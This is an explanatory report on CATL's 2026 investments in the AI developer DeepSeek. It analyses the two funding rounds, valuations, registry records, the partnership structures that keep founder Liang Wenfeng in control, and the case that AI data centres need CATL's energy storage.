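# Why the battery maker CATL became a leading investor in DeepSeek in 2026

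## CATL, DeepSeek and the June 2026 funding round

Contemporary Amperex Technology Co. Ltd. (CATL) is a Chinese company and the world's largest battery manufacturer. DeepSeek is a Chinese company that trains large AI models. In June 2026 DeepSeek closed its first funding round, worth about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion), to which CATL and its affiliated funds contributed about 5 billion yuan. Tencent, the owner of the messaging app WeChat, was the only outside investor that invested more. CATL invested more in DeepSeek's second round that autumn than it had in June.

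A battery maker is not an obvious backer for an AI company. In the Reuters Breakingviews column *DeepSeek's A-list investors tick three boxes*, Hamlin suggested that the stake could bring CATL revenue, know-how and favour in Beijing. Other commentators have focused on AI's electricity use. Testing these explanations requires the facts of the deal, for which the evidence is uneven. DeepSeek is a private company that publishes little about itself, so most of the figures come from unnamed people close to the negotiations or from China's company registry.

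### What CATL makes

CATL has its headquarters in Ningde, a city in the south-eastern province of Fujian, and its shares trade in Shenzhen and Hong Kong. Its chairman is Zeng Yuqun, known in English as Robin Zeng. The company mainly makes lithium-ion batteries for cars, buses and trucks. In April 2026 it held 46.64% of the Chinese market for vehicle batteries, while BYD, which also builds cars, held 16.83%.

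CATL's other large business is energy storage systems, which are stationary battery installations that store electricity for later use. A solar farm, for instance, can use one to sell its midday output in the evening. CATL's reported sales of these systems rose from 189 million yuan in 2018 to 62.44 billion in 2025. In the first half of 2026 they reached 53.26 billion, about 85% of the total for all of 2025.

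Some of the newer demand comes from AI data centres, which house AI chips and the power and cooling equipment the chips need. CATL had recently begun to pursue that market with power equipment and storage, Reuters reported in *DeepSeek Slated to Raise $7 Billion in Maiden Funding Round* (2026).

### DeepSeek and its turn to outside money

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models, and is run by the fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng. According to Yu (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, the fund chose the name DeepSeek in May 2023 for a new, independent organisation that would go beyond replicating ChatGPT and pursue human-level AI. DeepSeek releases its models openly for anyone to download and run. Two of them, V3 and R1, made it famous in early 2025 because they came close to the leading American systems at low cost. In April 2026 DeepSeek released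 a preview of V4, a model for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little human help. DeepSeek called it the best open model, though Reuters noted that outside evaluations placed it behind some American and Chinese competitors.

For three years Liang and High-Flyer funded DeepSeek and turned outside investors away. DeepSeek has not publicly explained why that changed. Reporters and people in the industry have pointed to the cost of computing, competition for staff, and the lack of a market price for employees' shares.

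The staffing problem was the more visible one in the spring. *DeepSeek's Reported Door Opening for Outside Investors* (Liu, 2026) listed researchers who had already left. Luo Fuli, a key contributor to the V2 model, went to the phone and car maker Xiaomi, Guo Daya reportedly went to ByteDance, and Ruan Chong went to the driving-software company DeepRoute.ai. By industry estimates, rivals were offering pay packages worth at least double DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's packages included stock options, which give an employee the right to buy shares at a set price. An option's value depends on the share's value, and DeepSeek had to set that itself because no outsider had bought its shares. An industry insider told Liu that top researchers would discount the options until an outside institution had bought shares at that price. The insider also thought the move to bring in outside investors had come too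 late.

DeepSeek's need for computing power explains the size of the round better than its need to put a market price on employees' stock options. The first reported target, $300 million, would have been enough to price the options, but it was very little in an industry where OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March. By June the target had grown about twenty-five-fold, which the options cannot account for. AI agents use far more computing power than chatbots do, and an entrepreneur whom Liu interviewed doubted that Liang could go on subsidising DeepSeek from High-Flyer indefinitely. In late June The Information, a US technology news site, reported a more specific trigger, DeepSeek's alarm at Mythos, a model from the American developer Anthropic.

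The computing explanation also has a limit. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told Reuters that DeepSeek has no reason to match its US rivals' budgets because Western export bans keep it from buying the most advanced American chips. Montufar-Helu also said that geopolitics largely confines DeepSeek's fundraising to China. That probably helps to explain who invested, since a company that needed 50 billion yuan from Chinese sources had to look to the country's richest corporations, including CATL.

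### From the first talks to the registry entry

In a funding round, a company raises money from a group of investors, usually by selling them new shares on the same terms after weeks or months of talks. The share price implies a value for the whole company, usually given as the post-money valuation, which includes the money just invested. If investors put 50 billion yuan into a company worth 300 billion, its post-money valuation is 350 billion.

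News of DeepSeek's funding talks broke on 17 April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Seeks to Raise Money at $10B-Plus Valuation* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that DeepSeek wanted at least $300 million at a valuation of at least $10 billion. Within days the valuation had doubled, which The Information's *Tencent, Alibaba in Talks to Invest in DeepSeek at $20 Billion-Plus Valuation* attributed to strong investor interest. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, is not on the final list of investors. Liu's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital* reported that on 28 April Liang raised his direct holding in DeepSeek from 1% to 34% by paying for an increase in its registered capital, the nominal sum that shareholders commit to a Chinese company.

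By 6 May, DeepSeek was reportedly in talks to raise $3 billion to $4 billion at a valuation of up to $50 billion. Reuters' *DeepSeek Targets $50 Billion Valuation in First Funding Round* (2026) named the Chinese state's national AI fund, which has 60 billion yuan, as a possible lead investor and reported that Tencent was also in talks.

CATL was first linked to the round on 22 May, when The Information cited two people with direct knowledge of the matter as saying that the company planned to invest. The report noted that CATL was also stepping up efforts to sell power equipment to AI data centres. The fundraising target had by then reached about 50 billion yuan. On 3 June, Reuters published sums for the main participants. Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Close to Sealing $7 Billion Funding in Historic AI Deal* (2026) reported that in the same week investors began signing term sheets, the outline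 agreements that precede a final contract, and described Tencent and CATL as the two biggest investors in the group.

Accounts differ on whether the round closed on 15 or 16 June, mostly because of time zones. The Information published the news late in the evening of 15 June in California, when it was already midday on 16 June in Beijing. National Business Daily's *DeepSeek首轮融资完成，传梁文锋砸200亿“一票独大* (2026), a Chinese report from the same day, gives 16 June. On 15 July, Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) reported that the company registry listed two new shareholders in DeepSeek's main operating company: the national AI fund, with about 0.28%, and a partnership called Hangzhou Chengli, with about 8.52%.

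Hangzhou Chengli is a limited partnership, a kind of fund in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners only supply money. Liang controls the general partner. CATL, Tencent and the other outside companies are limited partners, so they own shares in the partnership rather than in DeepSeek. They have no votes in DeepSeek and may not sell their shares for five years.

### Who paid what

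On 16 June, Yicai's *Deepseek首轮融资规模约75亿美元，创始人梁文锋为最大单一出资方* (2026) gave the fullest list of contributions, citing figures that the business site 36Kr had obtained from investment institutions. The table lists these sums alongside the shares of Hangzhou Chengli that Eastmoney found in the registry a month later.

| Investor | Reported sum (billion yuan) | Registered share of Hangzhou Chengli |
|---|---|---|
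| Liang Wenfeng, founder | about 20 | not among the listed partners |
| Tencent, internet company | about 10 | over 33% |
| CATL group | about 5 | about 16.7% |
| JD.com, online retailer | about 3 | about 10% |
| NetEase, games company | about 3 | about 10% |
| IDG Capital, investment firm | about 3 | about 10% |
| Monolith, investment firm | about 3 | 9.7% |
| Loyal Valley Capital, investment firm | about 1.5 | about 5% |
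| Shixiang, investment firm | about 1.5 | about 5% |
| National AI fund | about 0.98 | none; holds DeepSeek shares directly |

The reported contributions closely match the shares in the registry. The companies in the partnership reportedly contributed 30 billion yuan in total, of which Tencent's 10 billion would be a third and the CATL group's 5 billion a sixth, as in the registry. The figures for outside investors were first leaked, but public records now support them. The third row is labeled "CATL group" because the 5 billion includes money from Puquan Capital, an investment firm with ties to CATL.

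DeepSeek's registered capital figures do not support the largest reported item, Liang's 20 billion yuan. The company's registered capital was 15 million yuan after Liang's April payment and 16.4475 million in July. The increase equals 8.8% of the new total, the same as the combined stake of Hangzhou Chengli and the national AI fund, so none of the new shares can have gone to Liang. He may have paid in the 20 billion at another time or on other terms. Several news organisations have reported the figure independently, but it rests on unnamed sources until a prospectus or an audited account appears.

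The national AI fund supplied about 2% of the money, much less than reports in early May had suggested, while Liang supplied nearly two fifths. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*, linked Liang's dominant share to a wish to keep control of the company's direction. According to Jiang's source, Liang told investors at an online meeting in May that DeepSeek would work on whatever made its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else.

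Some trade publications put CATL's contribution at $1 billion, which is too high. CATL put in 5 billion yuan, or about $740 million at the early June exchange rate. That was about a tenth of the whole round and about a sixth of the money from outside investors.

### How much DeepSeek was worth

Reuters and Jiang put the size of the round at about 50 billion yuan, The Information at more than 50 billion, and Yicai at about 51 billion, which matches the sum of the individual contributions.

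Sources agree less on DeepSeek's valuation. Yicai put it close to 400 billion yuan after the investment, and Jiang put it at about 400 billion. Before the round closed, Reuters had given a range of 350 to 400 billion. EMSNow's *DeepSeek Completes First Funding Round, Raises Over CNY 50 Billion* gives a valuation above 330 billion, and a figure of about 330 billion was still circulating in November. This lower figure may just be a loose conversion of The Information's "more than $50 billion", since $50 billion was worth about 338 billion yuan in June.

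Filings by two listed companies gave better evidence of DeepSeek's valuation. Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker, had put 40 million yuan into a fund that invested in DeepSeek, and stock-exchange rules required it to disclose the terms. Reuters reported that its filing of 16 July showed the fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect stake of 0.8265%, which implies a value of 350.88 billion yuan for DeepSeek. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) treated this as a post-money valuation of more than 350 billion yuan. Jiuan Medical disclosed an investment of 750 million yuan for about 0.21%, which implies roughly 357 billion. Reuters cautioned that the filings do not state whether the funds bought new or existing shares, or what rights came with them, so these figures are values implied by particular transactions, not an official price for the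 round.

The registry figures lead to the same conclusion, however. If the partners in Hangzhou Chengli paid 30 billion yuan for 8.52% of DeepSeek, the company was worth about 352 billion yuan. The national AI fund's payment of 0.98 billion yuan for about 0.28% implies a valuation of 350 billion. At a valuation of 400 billion, 30 billion yuan would have bought only 7.5%. The best estimate of DeepSeek's valuation when CATL first invested is therefore about 350 billion yuan, or $52 billion.

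### What the two companies have confirmed

Very little of this comes from the companies themselves. CATL and Tencent declined to comment when Reuters asked them about the round on 3 June, and DeepSeek did not reply. *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, published in The Standard, noted that Reuters could not immediately verify The Information's account of the deal when it closed. In July Reuters noted that DeepSeek had never publicly detailed the round and, as a private company, had no routine duty to do so. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, reported that DeepSeek had still said nothing about the sums in the second round as of 19 November. By then its two rounds had reportedly raised about 156.5 billion yuan.

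CATL's investment is documented in the registry, which lists a CATL subsidiary, Ningbo Meishan Bonded Port Area Wending Investment, as the second-largest partner in Hangzhou Chengli. The amount CATL paid is a strong inference from the leaked sums, the registered percentages and the filings of two much smaller investors.

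## What CATL's stake consists of, and whose money paid for it

CATL holds its DeepSeek stake indirectly. In the first round it bought into a partnership that owns DeepSeek shares, and in the second it invested through funds that bought into another such partnership. These layers limit what CATL can do with its investment. They also make it harder to tell whose money was invested, and press reports credit "CATL" with sums that came partly from its chairman's investment company and partly from outsiders. Over the two rounds, the CATL group invested about 15 billion yuan in DeepSeek for a stake of about 2.8%, and CATL itself probably paid about a third of the money.

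### The terms for outside investors

Almost everything the public knows about the terms of the first round comes from one article in The Information, which cited two people familiar with the deal. *DeepSeek完成500亿元创纪录融资，交易架构设计特殊* (陈, 2026) relayed that article in Chinese, and The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* summarised it in English, so their agreement adds no independent support. The company registry supports the central term, that investors paid into a partnership run by Liang and not into DeepSeek. The remaining terms rest on The Information's sources.

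A company called Hangzhou Chengce is the general partner of Hangzhou Chengli, the first-round partnership, so it votes the partnership's DeepSeek shares. Liu reported that Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce. The buyers got a claim on DeepSeek's value, while Liang's company kept the votes. Normally, buyers of new shares also get votes, which reduces the founder's share of the votes. About 8.8% of DeepSeek went to new shareholders in June, but Liang gave up the votes on only the 0.28% that the national AI fund bought.

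The five-year ban on selling, or lock-up, is unusual. Ordinary start-ups set no such condition, 陈 noted, and investors in ByteDance and OpenAI trade those companies' shares privately. People close to Liang said he is committed to releasing AI models openly and used the lock-up to screen out investors looking for a quick sale. 智东西's *DeepSeek千亿融资名单曝光：宁德时代领投，vivo、美团等在列* (2026) relayed a later report by The Information that the lock-up ends early if DeepSeek lists on a stock exchange. Otherwise, CATL cannot sell the stake it bought in June 2026 until the middle of 2031.

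In return, investors received privileged access to DeepSeek's financial information and priority if they want to invest in later rounds. Both rights are common in venture deals, but the access is more useful than usual here because DeepSeek publishes so little about itself. It should let CATL follow DeepSeek's finances, which other suppliers and customers have to guess at.

According to one of The Information's sources, Liang's team also asked to check the real identity of the limited partners in every fund that took part, so that DeepSeek would not end up with owners it had never heard of. This can happen because a fund invests other people's money, and its partners may themselves be funds. CATL's second investment came through funds with several partners. If Liang's team kept this condition for that round, it knows whose money came in under CATL's name, though the public does not.

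None of the reported terms obliges DeepSeek to buy anything from CATL or gives CATL a say in DeepSeek's research, so the stake would be a poor way for a supplier to gain leverage over a customer. The business publication 巨潮WAVE argued in *成为 DeepSeek 的股东有什么好处* (2026) that weak rights can still suit a small shareholder. It reasoned that if one carmaker could steer DeepSeek's products, rival carmakers would hesitate to rely on them, so DeepSeek's independence keeps its market large and protects the value of everyone's shares. This explains why CATL might accept having no votes, but it applies equally to every other investor and so gives no reason for CATL in particular to invest.

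### The exception for the state's AI fund

The national AI fund, by contrast, bought its shares directly from DeepSeek, can vote them, and is not subject to the five-year lock-up. The registry confirms the direct purchase, while The Information reported the voting rights and the exemption from the lock-up.

The fund held only 0.28% of DeepSeek after the first round, a fifth of the CATL group's stake, so its votes cannot change any decision that Liang cares about. Investing more did not bring more influence in this deal. DeepSeek gave votes to the fund, which paid about 1 billion yuan, but refused them to Tencent, which paid ten times as much. The CATL group paid 5 billion yuan and was also held to the standard terms.

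### The second round

DeepSeek started raising money again within weeks of closing the first round. In late July it aimed to raise at least 10 billion yuan, at a valuation of at least 480 billion yuan before the new money, according to the Bloomberg report *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). The talks then stopped, and DeepSeek told some prospective investors who had expected to sign agreements in the coming days that they would not.

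A transcript that had spread on Chinese social media triggered the pause. It purported to record Liang telling investors during the first round how heavily AI development relied on Nvidia's chips and how far China lagged behind the United States. Bloomberg did not verify the transcript. Its sources said the pause stemmed partly from Liang's frustration over the online reports, and that DeepSeek might resume the deal later.

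The pause was probably short. Liu found in the registry that Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership that eventually received the investors' money, dates from August. Liu reported that DeepSeek first sought 50 billion yuan in mid-July, raised the target twice because demand was strong, and finished with about 105.5 billion. Bloomberg's figure of 10 billion is compatible with this account because it was a minimum, and Fan and Li noted that the total could go higher. The Information also reported that DeepSeek doubled the round partway through, and gave rising chip prices as one reason.

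CATL's part in the second round became public on 22 October, when foreign media named it as a main investor in a round of about 100 billion yuan, according to 虎嗅网's *梁文锋雪中送炭曾毓群* (2026). Eight days later The Information reported that DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors, including 10 billion yuan each from Tencent and the CATL group. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) put the post-money valuation at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion).

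Tencent had invested the same amount again, while the CATL group had invested twice as much as before. Priority in later rounds is often meant to let existing investors keep their percentage when a company issues new shares. The CATL group held about 1.4% of DeepSeek after the first round and could have kept that share by supplying 1.4% of the new money, or about 1.5 billion yuan. It supplied more than six times as much. Demand far exceeded the original target, so DeepSeek could have given much of that allocation to other investors. The amount was therefore Liang's choice as well as CATL's.

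### What the registry adds

On 19 November Chinese media found the second round in the company registry. DeepSeek's registered capital had risen by 21.1%, from 16.4475 million yuan to 19.9187 million. Hangzhou Chengyan had taken in 31 new partners and become a shareholder with 17.265% of DeepSeek, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. Liang's company, Hangzhou Chengce, is the general partner of Hangzhou Chengyan too, and still makes its decisions even though Hangzhou Chengce's share of its capital had fallen from 83.33% to 0.0001%. The second-round investors have no votes either, 郑 reported. Neither 郑 nor Liu mentioned a lock-up for the second round.

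The two partnerships together now hold about 24% of DeepSeek. Liang controls the general partner of both, so CATL's money helped pay for DeepSeek's expansion without weakening his control of the company.

Tencent's subsidiary holds 9.5653% of the Hangzhou Chengyan partnership, and three funds linked to CATL together hold the same percentage. If that percentage cost 10 billion yuan, the whole partnership cost about 104.5 billion. The national AI fund reportedly put in another 1 billion, which brings the total to the reported 105.5 billion. The AI fund also appears from the registry to have bought its shares directly again. The new shares make up about 17.43% of DeepSeek, and Hangzhou Chengyan holds 17.265%. The difference of 0.16% is what roughly 1 billion yuan would have bought.

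If 104.5 billion yuan bought 17.265% of DeepSeek, the company was worth about 605.5 billion, some 10 billion less than the reported valuation. A value of 500 billion before the round plus the 105.5 billion raised would also give 605.5 billion. The gap is under 2% and may come from an error in the reported valuation or from terms that the registry does not record. It does not affect the size of CATL's stake, which depends only on the registered percentages.

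The registry does not confirm how much the partners paid, however. Their registered contributions to Hangzhou Chengyan total about 3.44 billion yuan, a thirtieth of what they reportedly paid. The figure of 10 billion yuan comes from press reports and is consistent with the registered percentages.

### Whose money it was in the first round

CATL used its own money for most of its first-round stake. Eastmoney reported in July that CATL's subsidiary Ningbo Wending holds about 11.7% of the partnership Hangzhou Chengli, and that Puquan Capital, the investment firm linked to CATL, holds about 5%. The partnership's investors reportedly paid 30 billion yuan in total, so Ningbo Wending would have paid about 3.5 billion and Puquan about 1.5 billion. Together that is the 5 billion yuan the press attributed to CATL.

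Ningbo Wending is a wholly owned subsidiary, so its 3.5 billion yuan belongs entirely to CATL and its shareholders. The source of Puquan's 1.5 billion is less clear. A CATL subsidiary owns 45% of the fund manager Xiamen Puquan, the firm behind the Puquan name, according to *宁德时代4亿元参投上海时代宸远创投基金 认缴比例26.64%* (2026), a summary of a CATL announcement on the finance site 金融界. The stake is held as a limited partner, and CATL declared no other connection with the firm. The money a fund manager invests belongs to the partners in each fund, so the 45% stake doesn't show how much of the 1.5 billion, if any, is CATL's.

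### The three funds in the second round

CATL changed its method for the second round. Three funds, Xiamen Shidai Yiyuan, Xiamen Shidai Shenyuan and Fujian Shidai Zeyuan, hold the CATL group's 9.5653% stake in Hangzhou Chengyan, and Ningbo Wending is not listed among the partners under its own name. CATL supplied only a small part of the money in at least two of the funds, although they look like CATL subsidiaries because "Shidai" ("era") is also part of CATL's Chinese name.

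CATL announced its investments in Yiyuan and Shenyuan on 15 September, while DeepSeek's second round was under way. 金融界's *宁德时代两附属参投创投基金 合计认缴16.2亿元* (2026) lists 5.768 billion yuan in commitments from Yiyuan's partners, including 1.12 billion (19.4%) from Ningbo Wending and 4.48 billion (77.7%) from a company called Xiamen Ruiting. The remaining 168 million must have come from Xiamen Puquan, the only other party to the agreement.

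Xiamen Ruiting is CATL's controlling shareholder, with 22.04% of the company, and Zeng Yuqun, CATL's chairman, controls it. The evidence for Zeng's control comes from 2024 documents. Until February 2024, Zeng shared control of CATL with Li Ping under an agreement to act together. The credit-rating agency Lianhe (联合资信) recorded in *关于宁德时代新能源科技股份有限公司实际控制人解除一致行动关系暨变更实际控制人的关注公告* (2024) that Zeng became the sole person in ultimate control when they ended the agreement. A shareholding report issued under CATL's Chinese name, 宁德时代 (2024), lists Xiamen Ruiting, Zeng and Li as joint filers. If Zeng alone controls CATL and Xiamen Ruiting is its controlling shareholder, Zeng must control Xiamen Ruiting, although other people may own part of it.

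So nearly four fifths of the money in Yiyuan came from the chairman's side. CATL classified the fund as a joint investment with a related party, the usual label when a listed company invests alongside its controlling shareholder. Under the rules, the investment did not need approval from CATL's board or shareholders. The Information's description of the second-round investor as CATL "and its chairman" fits these figures better than the many reports that mention CATL alone.

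Shenyuan has different backers. Its partners committed 4.9 billion yuan, of which a CATL subsidiary called Mindong Shidai committed 500 million, or 10.2%. The remaining 4.4 billion came from other partners, including an investment arm of Zijin Mining, a Chinese mining group. CATL said the investment was not a related-party transaction, which suggests that Xiamen Ruiting has no part in the fund. CATL will not consolidate Shenyuan, according to 金融界's *宁德时代：附属企业闽东时代拟认缴50000万元参与投资厦门时代深远创业投资基金合伙企业（有限合伙），占基金10.2041%认缴比例* (2026). Its accounts will therefore show an interest in the fund, not the fund's individual holdings.

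The available evidence doesn't show CATL's share of Zeyuan. 巨潮WAVE's essay gives CATL's percentages for the other two funds but says only that Zeyuan has several contributors. It warns against attributing all three funds' holdings to the listed company.

As summarised by 金融界, neither of CATL's September announcements mentioned DeepSeek. CATL described Yiyuan as a fund for the battery and clean-energy supply chain, industrial uses of AI and robotics, and technology ventures. Shenyuan was to invest in AI, robotics and other advanced technology. CATL said that investing through Shenyuan, with the help of professional managers, would expand its presence in these fields.

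Xiamen Puquan probably raised the two funds with DeepSeek in mind, judging by their size and timing. Their partners committed a total of 10.668 billion yuan, slightly more than the 10 billion that the CATL group put into DeepSeek, about five weeks before news of that investment broke. This remains an inference, because the funds can make many other investments and partners in such funds often pay in their commitments over time.

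The arrangement makes CATL's connection to DeepSeek less direct than it was in June. In Shenyuan, for example, CATL's subsidiary is a limited partner in a fund that Xiamen Puquan manages, and the fund is a limited partner in a partnership that Liang controls.

### How large the stake is

The CATL group's stake follows from the registered percentages. In the first round Ningbo Wending and Puquan acquired about 16.7% of a partnership that held 8.52% of DeepSeek:

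16.7% × 8.52% ≈ 1.42%

Dividing the 5 billion yuan they reportedly paid by the valuation of about 350 billion gives nearly the same answer, 1.43%. DeepSeek then issued new shares in the second round, and these make up about 17.4% of the enlarged company. Everyone who had invested earlier now owns a smaller percentage of it:

1.42% × (1 − 0.174) ≈ 1.17%

The second-round funds hold 9.5653% of a partnership that owns 17.265% of DeepSeek:

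9.5653% × 17.265% ≈ 1.65%

The CATL group's combined stake in DeepSeek is about 2.8%, compared with about 4% for Tencent by the same method. The CATL group paid twice as much in the second round as in the first but received only a slightly larger stake, because DeepSeek's share price had risen sharply.

| Investor | Round | Implied payment (billion yuan) | Stake in DeepSeek after both rounds | CATL's own part |
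|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Wending | First | about 3.5 | about 0.82% | all of it |
| Puquan Capital | First | about 1.5 | about 0.35% | unclear |
| Yiyuan, Shenyuan and Zeyuan funds | Second | about 10 | about 1.65% | 19.4% of Yiyuan, 10.2% of Shenyuan, unclear for Zeyuan |
| CATL group | Both | about 15 | about 2.8% | probably about a third |

The listed company's own share is harder to estimate, because the reports give only a combined figure for the three funds' holding. The simplest assumption is that Yiyuan and Shenyuan supplied nearly all of the 10 billion yuan, since they had enough money to do so. If each contributed in proportion to its size, the money divides as follows:

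- CATL's subsidiaries paid about 1.5 billion yuan.
- Xiamen Ruiting, the chairman's company, paid about 4.2 billion.
- Zijin's investment arm and the other outside partners in Shenyuan paid about 4.1 billion.
- Xiamen Puquan paid most of the small remainder.

CATL contributed between 1.49 and 1.55 billion yuan to the second round, depending on how the two funds divided the investment within the limits of their size. At 1.5 billion, this bought about 0.25% of DeepSeek. With the 0.82% that Ningbo Wending holds from the first round, the listed company's stake comes to a little over 1%.

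A large contribution from Zeyuan would change the result. If the three funds had paid equal amounts, CATL would have contributed about 1 billion yuan through Yiyuan and Shenyuan, plus an unknown share of Zeyuan's 3.3 billion. Part of Puquan's first-round holding could also be CATL's. Still assuming equal payments, the listed company would own between about 1% and 1.9% of DeepSeek, depending on the size of those two shares. That is less than the 2.8% a CATL shareholder would assume from the press reports.

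On the simplest assumption, CATL spent about 5 billion yuan of its own money over the two rounds. It earned an average of 230 million yuan a day in the third quarter of 2026, according to 虎嗅网, so that is only about three weeks' profit.

CATL's business interests can also explain only part of the investment, because most of the second-round money appears to have come from Xiamen Ruiting and the outside partners in Shenyuan. If DeepSeek bought batteries or power equipment from CATL, CATL would profit directly. Xiamen Ruiting would profit only through its 22% stake in CATL, and the outside partners would have no claim on those profits through the fund. For these investors, the investment had to make sense mainly as a bet on the value of DeepSeek itself.

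## The argument that AI needs electricity and CATL can supply it

The most common explanation for CATL's investment is that AI data centres use a great deal of electricity, and CATL sells equipment that stores and delivers it. CATL began making this case in 2024, long before it had any known connection with DeepSeek. Its executives spoke in general terms, but reporters and analysts applied the argument to DeepSeek.

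### What CATL's executives have said

Zeng made this argument on 7 November 2024 in an interview for Reuters' *Chinese giant CATL pushes beyond batteries into power grids, EV platforms* (2024). He expected that building and running zero-carbon electricity grids could become a business "ten times" as large as supplying vehicle batteries, which had brought in about $40 billion the year before. CATL wanted to build independent energy systems big enough for a huge data centre or a city, with partners providing the solar panels and wind turbines. Zeng said many data-centre companies were asking whether CATL could really supply them with fully green power, and that these companies had money but not the technology.

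In early 2026 data centres were still a small part of what CATL told the public. Zeng's speech in Dubai on 3 February, which CATL published as *Robin Zeng: Unlocking the Sustainable Energy Era with Zero-Carbon Technology* (2026), was mainly about renewable power and storage. The only data centre he discussed belonged to SenseTime, a Chinese AI company. CATL was using AI there to help manage the fluctuating power demand of computing tasks. About 1,350 investors joined CATL's results call on 9 March, and none of the thirteen questions in CATL's record of the call concerns data centres.

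By mid-April investors were asking CATL about data centres. Dolphin Research's *CATL (1Q26 Trans)* (2026), a third-party English transcript of the first-quarter results call, quotes management as calling energy availability "the binding constraint" on new data centres in China, the United States and elsewhere. Management said that gas turbines or the grid alone could not meet the demand. In the extreme case, a data centre with no grid connection might need 15 to 20 gigawatt-hours of storage. That would be a very large order even for CATL, which sold roughly 65 gigawatt-hours of storage batteries in the third quarter. Dolphin Research posted the transcript on 16 April, the day before news of DeepSeek's funding talks broke, so CATL was already making the argument before questions about the stake arose.

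Ni Jun, CATL's chief manufacturing officer, made the same point at the Siemens Tech Summit China 2026. "At the end of AI is an energy system," Ni said, according to the trade publication BEST Magazine. Ni added that conventional power systems are not ready for AI data centres, whose power demand fluctuates quickly and can stay at its peak for long periods.

Zeng made the argument most briefly in an interview that 钛媒体's *宁德时代投资 DeepSeek，是曾毓群的一场 AI 阳谋* quoted on 9 June 2026 without naming the interviewer. He said that CATL treats AI as a tool and does not aim to compete with AI companies. But AI runs on energy, he argued, so every token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes, is ultimately energy too. He hoped CATL could help supply energy to AI data centres. His remark counts against the idea that CATL bought the stake to become a model developer.

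None of these published remarks mentions DeepSeek; commentators made the connection. 钛媒体 called data centres the main area where the two companies' interests overlap, and noted that in April DeepSeek had advertised for someone to manage a data-centre project in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia. The DoNews column *宁德时代为何挤进了DeepSeek的大名单* (2026) argued that the investment would tie CATL to one of China's leading users of computing power and get its equipment considered for purchase early.

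The DoNews column also suggested why CATL would choose DeepSeek over its competitors. Zhipu and MiniMax, two other Chinese model developers, rent computing power from cloud companies, which handle the electricity. DeepSeek's parent fund, High-Flyer, built its own computing clusters, spending 200 million yuan on the first in 2019 and 1 billion on the second in 2021. A developer that builds its own data centres has to arrange its own power, so it might want an energy company as a shareholder.

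### The argument in five steps

Put together from these statements and commentaries, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI's demand for electricity is growing fast.
2. The supply of power limits AI's growth in China.
3. Batteries and power equipment relieve that limit.
4. CATL needs a new market because competition is squeezing its margins on batteries.
5. A stake in a model developer helps CATL to enter that market.

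CATL's executives have publicly argued that AI needs more power and that storage can help provide it. They have not said that shrinking margins drove the company towards data centres, or that owning part of DeepSeek will win CATL orders.

### How much electricity AI needs

DoNews cited three forecasts that demand for electricity would grow fast, though at different rates. The International Energy Agency expected the world's data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from 415 in 2024, or about 15% growth a year. Goldman Sachs expected consumption in 2030 to be 220% higher than in 2023, an increase of some 905 terawatt-hours. Morgan Stanley forecast growth of about 24% a year in Asia between 2023 and 2030, faster than in Europe or the United States, mostly because so many people would use AI models once they were released. By November 2026 the International Energy Agency had raised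 its 2030 forecast slightly, to 1,000 terawatt-hours.

These figures cover the world or the whole of Asia. For China alone, the International Energy Agency put data-centre consumption at roughly 100 terawatt-hours in 2024, about a quarter of the world total. China used more than 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, so data centres account for about 1% of its consumption. If their demand grew by 24% a year until 2030, they would need less than 4% of what the country uses today. AI's demand for power is growing fast enough to create a good market for suppliers, but it does not make power scarce in China.

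### Whether power or chips hold back AI in China

Much of the evidence for a power shortage comes from outside China. 虎嗅网 cited Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, who said the company had AI chips it could not install because it lacked power and ready buildings. It also pointed to PJM, the grid that serves the densest cluster of American data centres. The price PJM pays power stations to be available rose more than elevenfold between the 2024/25 and 2026/27 delivery years. DoNews relied on a complaint about electricity in Taiwan by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

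DeepSeek reportedly enlarged its second funding round to meet the rising price of AI chips and to build up reserves in case an AI bubble burst. No one has reported that it raised money because electricity was short or expensive. The Information's sources, as relayed by 智东西, said that the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose in China from about 15 million yuan to about 19 million during the four months of the round. The higher figure is more than five times the price in most other countries. American export controls and a worldwide shortage of memory chips restrict supply.

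By a rough calculation, the servers cost far more than the electricity to run them. All 105.5 billion yuan of the second round would buy about 5,500 servers at 19 million yuan each. Based on Nvidia's specifications, each server draws about 15 kilowatts, so together they would need a little over 80 megawatts, not counting cooling. VNET, a data-centre operator in which CATL-linked investors have agreed to take a large stake, had 1,007 megawatts in service at the end of June in its wholesale business alone. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run one server around the clock would cost about 70,000 yuan a year. The 4-million-yuan increase in the server's price would pay for more than fifty years of that electricity.

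Supporters of the electricity argument can reply that even if a country has plenty of power, a particular data centre may lack the right kind. Their best evidence is a government target for renewable energy. According to 虎嗅网, four government departments set a target for new data centres in the national computing hubs, the regions where the state wants data centres concentrated, to get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources by the end of 2025. Inner Mongolia is one of the hubs, so the target may well matter to DeepSeek's project in Ulanqab. A data centre may also take power directly from a wind or solar farm, but then the developers have to plan the generation, the power line and the data centre's demand together.

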